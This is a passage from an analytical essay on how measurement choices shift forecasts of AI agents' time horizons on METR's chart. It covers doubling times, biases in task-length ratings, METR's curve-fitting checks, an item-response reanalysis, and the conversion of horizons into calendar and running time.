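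Doubling times also differ between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which draws on existing benchmarks, found that Tesla's self-driving software was improving at about 0.6 doublings a year, or one doubling every 20 months. At that rate, a factor of 5 would move a self-driving forecast by almost four years. The last row of the first table assumes that AI agents improve as fast at screen-based tasks as at software tasks. If they improve more slowly, the shift is longer than the table shows.

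### When the factor depends on task length

METR's chart has a logarithmic vertical axis, so multiplying every horizon by the same number moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. The doubling time therefore stays the same. A factor that varies with task length moves some points further than others and changes the slope, which gives the forecaster the wrong doubling time as well as the wrong starting point.

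Errors in the times of long tasks can change the estimated doubling time as well as the starting point. Suppose METR's times are right for 1-hour tasks, but its 16-hour tasks really take 8 hours. If horizons appear to have grown from 1 hour to 16 in 14.4 months, that looks like four doublings at 3.6 months each, but it was really three at 4.8 months each. Extrapolating from 16 hours at the faster rate gives a wait of 12 months for a horizon of one working month. Starting from 8 hours at the slower rate gives 21 months. The forecast date therefore moves by 9 months, while the formula with k = 2, which assumes the same error at every task length, would have moved it by less than 4.

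A forecast based on the chart's whole history would be less affected by these differences, since doubling times changed by less than 10% in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis. The forecasts that attract the most attention are the most vulnerable to them, as they take their doubling time from the last year or two.

Nobody knows whether the time ratings for long tasks are too high or too low overall, because random errors tend to make the longest ratings too high, while discarding failed attempts makes ratings too low.

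The gap between insiders and newcomers is another factor that probably changes with task length. The next table uses the three models that fit METR's small experiment: a fixed 80 extra minutes, 70 minutes plus 2.1 times the insider's time, and a constant ratio of 12. Each entry shows how many months later agents reach the stated length when it is measured in insider hours rather than baseline hours, for D = 3.6 and D = 7.

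| Insider's time for the task | Fixed 80 minutes | Mixture | Always 12 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4 / 9 | 6 / 12 | 13 / 25 |
| 8 hours | 0.8 / 1.6 | 4 / 8 | 13 / 25 |
| 40 hours | 0.2 / 0.3 | 4 / 8 | 13 / 25 |
| 167 hours | under 0.1 | 4 / 8 | 13 / 25 |

For a forecast about month-long tasks, the context gap could therefore delay the date by anywhere from a couple of days to two years. The constant ratio is the least plausible of the three for tasks that long. It seems reasonable to allow for a delay of 4 to 8 months, though four pairs of timings are a poor basis for any figure.

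A shrinking gap would also change the slope. With a fixed overhead of 80 minutes, an agent whose horizon grows from 2 hours to 4 goes from 40 minutes of insider work to 2 hours 40 minutes, which is two doublings instead of one. A chart drawn in insider hours would therefore rise faster than METR's while horizons are a few hours long, but at almost the same rate between 40 and 80 hours.

The gap that Naam describes between benchmarks and delegated work would instead make the trend line less steep, because he finds that the gap is widening. His central figures for OpenAI are an internal 80% horizon of 12 minutes and a benchmark horizon 33 times as long. Suppose the benchmark horizon doubles every 3.6 months. If the gap stayed at 33 times, the internal horizon would reach 8 hours in 19 months. If the gap doubled every year, the internal horizon would double only every 5.1 months and take 27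 months to reach 8 hours. The earlier objections to his figures apply here too.

### METR's tests of its own modelling choices

Some of the uncertainty comes from the curve fitted to a model's successes and failures to estimate its horizon. METR examined this in March 2026, after finding that its fitting procedure had mistakenly penalized steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' horizons less.

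The analysis then replaced the standard curve with about ten alternatives. One gave all models the same slope. Another capped success at 99.5%, because even people occasionally fail trivial tasks. Others used curves with higher failure rates on easy tasks, or averaged the success rate over tasks of similar length. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

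By the formula, cutting the 50% horizon by 35% delays a 50% forecast by 2 months at D = 3.6 or 4 months at D = 7. Doubling the 80% horizon brings an 80% forecast forward by 3.6 or 7 months. The choice of curve can therefore delay the 50% forecast and bring the 80% forecast forward for the same models.

To compare the curves, METR left out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicted each model's results on it. The version with a single shared slope gave the best predictions. If all models have the same slope, the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons is the same for all of them, so k is constant and the formula applies exactly. If slopes differ, the 80% horizon can have its own doubling time, as it seemed to in OpenAI's data on delegated tasks.

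Even then, "80% success" can be defined in two ways. Zhao cites an analysis by Jonas Moss that allows tasks of equal length to differ in difficulty. An agent's 80% horizon then depends on whether the 80% refers to a task of typical difficulty or to one drawn at random, which might be unusually hard. The two horizons differ about tenfold, which shifts the forecast date by 12 or 23 months.

The choice of tasks can matter more than the choice of curve. When METR dropped the roughly 15% of its tasks that are public, most models' 50% horizons changed by only 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. That fall equals 3 months of progress at the fast rate, or 5 at the slow one. Nearly all of it came from the five RE-Bench problems, on which the model did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and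 METR considers the scores legitimate. METR regards the mix of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of 2 in each direction.

The correction for noisy task times, for example, is not a constant factor. METR estimated that 80% of individual baseliners' times fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. It then added more noise to the data, recorded how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. For Opus 4.6, four curves gave corrected horizons between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes. They agreed much better than before the correction, though the extrapolation is very uncertain.

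The same correction made little difference to the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5, so it mainly lowers the most recent horizons and slows the recent trend. Suppose one model has a horizon of 3 hours and another, released six months later, has a horizon of 12 hours, which gives a doubling time of 3 months. If noise has inflated only the later figure, and the correction cuts it by 36%, the doubling time becomes 4.4 months.

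### An uneven scale

So far the calculations have treated each doubling of human time as an equal step for AI. Nguyen and Fithian tested this in October 2026 with METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They used item-response theory, a set of methods from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question from the same table of right and wrong answers. In simplified form, their model is

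log-odds of success = ability − b × difficulty

difficulty = f(log2 of human time) + task-family effect + task effect

In METR's curve, f is in effect a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian let it be any smooth curve that never falls, and used the same f for every AI system. The other two terms allow some tasks, and some of the 79 families of related tasks, to be harder or easier than expected for their length. Repeated runs of one system on one task tend to end the same way, and the model also accounts for this.

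They fitted the model to about four fifths of the task families, predicted results on the rest, and repeated this until every family had been left out once. On all 12 measures of accuracy, their predictions were better on average than those of the straight-line version with a shared slope. Much of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest systems, the competing curves were nearly the same.

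The fitted f is nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, which affects how quickly horizons grow. If AI ability rises by a fixed amount each month, the local doubling time is

D = (rise in difficulty per doubling of human time) / (rise in ability per month)

Where f is flat, a small gain in ability lengthens the horizon a lot. For illustration, suppose ability rises by one unit every 7 months, and difficulty generally rises by one unit per doubling of task length, but by only 0.2 units per doubling between 2 and 30 minutes. The horizon would then grow from 2 to 30 minutes in 5.5 months, compared with 27 months at a steady 7-month doubling time.

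Leading models passed 30 minutes long ago, so this stretch hardly affects a forecast made now. The concern is with lengths beyond 30 hours, where Nguyen and Fithian see no a priori reason for the straight line to continue. At the current doubling time of 3.6 months, another fivefold increase takes 8 months if f stays as steep as it is now, 4 months if it becomes half as steep, and 17 months if it becomes twice as steep.

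Nguyen and Fithian's ability estimates, rescaled to the units of METR's chart, match METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than their own horizon estimates do. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of general ability on these tasks than of the human hours on its axis. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, which they treat as an observation because their model does not use release dates. But the trend in ability could continue smoothly for years while labels such as "40 hours" or "167 hours" became less and less accurate.

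### Why calendar time and running time need their own forecasts

Converting a horizon into calendar duration would require a fixed ratio of clock hours to baseline hours, but the ratio varies between tasks. The invented bug fix has a baseline time of 10 hours and takes 144 hours to merge, a ratio of 14. The COCOMO formula gives a project of 100 person-months (15,200 working hours) a duration of 14.4 months, or about 10,500 clock hours, a ratio of 0.7. Applying the bug fix's ratio to the large project would misplace a forecast date by 16 months at D = 3.6 or 31 months at D = 7.

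One could let the ratio vary with project size. In COCOMO, schedule grows as effort to the power 0.38, so if agents' horizons doubled every 3.6 months, the calendar duration of human projects of matching size would double every 9.5 months. If horizons doubled every 7 months, it would double every 18 months. However, Boehm's smallest project needed about 5 person-months, well above any horizon METR has measured.

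Size is also only part of the explanation. If a reviewer had approved the bug fix on the first day, the ratio would have been 2.4 or less with the same task, baseline time and agent. A forecast of when agents will finish "six-day" jobs therefore has to include how long people will take to respond.

Agent wall-clock time has a similar problem. METR notes that agents' speed relative to people varies with the model, the task and the set-up. Published running times vary even more relative to the models' horizons. The 30-hour run that Anthropic announced for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was about 15 times that model's horizon, while the 42-minute turn that Anthropic compared with Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was about a seventh of that horizon. These ratios differ by a factor of 100, which the formula would convert to 24 or 47 months. However, the 30-hour run was a single showcase, while the 42-minute turn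 was the longest of many ordinary ones.

Agent speed also changes over time. Suppose an agent with a 4-hour horizon works five times as fast as a person, so a task at its horizon takes 48 minutes. A later agent has a 40-hour horizon and works ten times as fast, so a task at its horizon takes 4 hours. The horizon has grown tenfold and the running time fivefold. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months, running times doubled about every 5.2 months. A company could also shorten running times by switching to faster chips, without changing what its agents can do.
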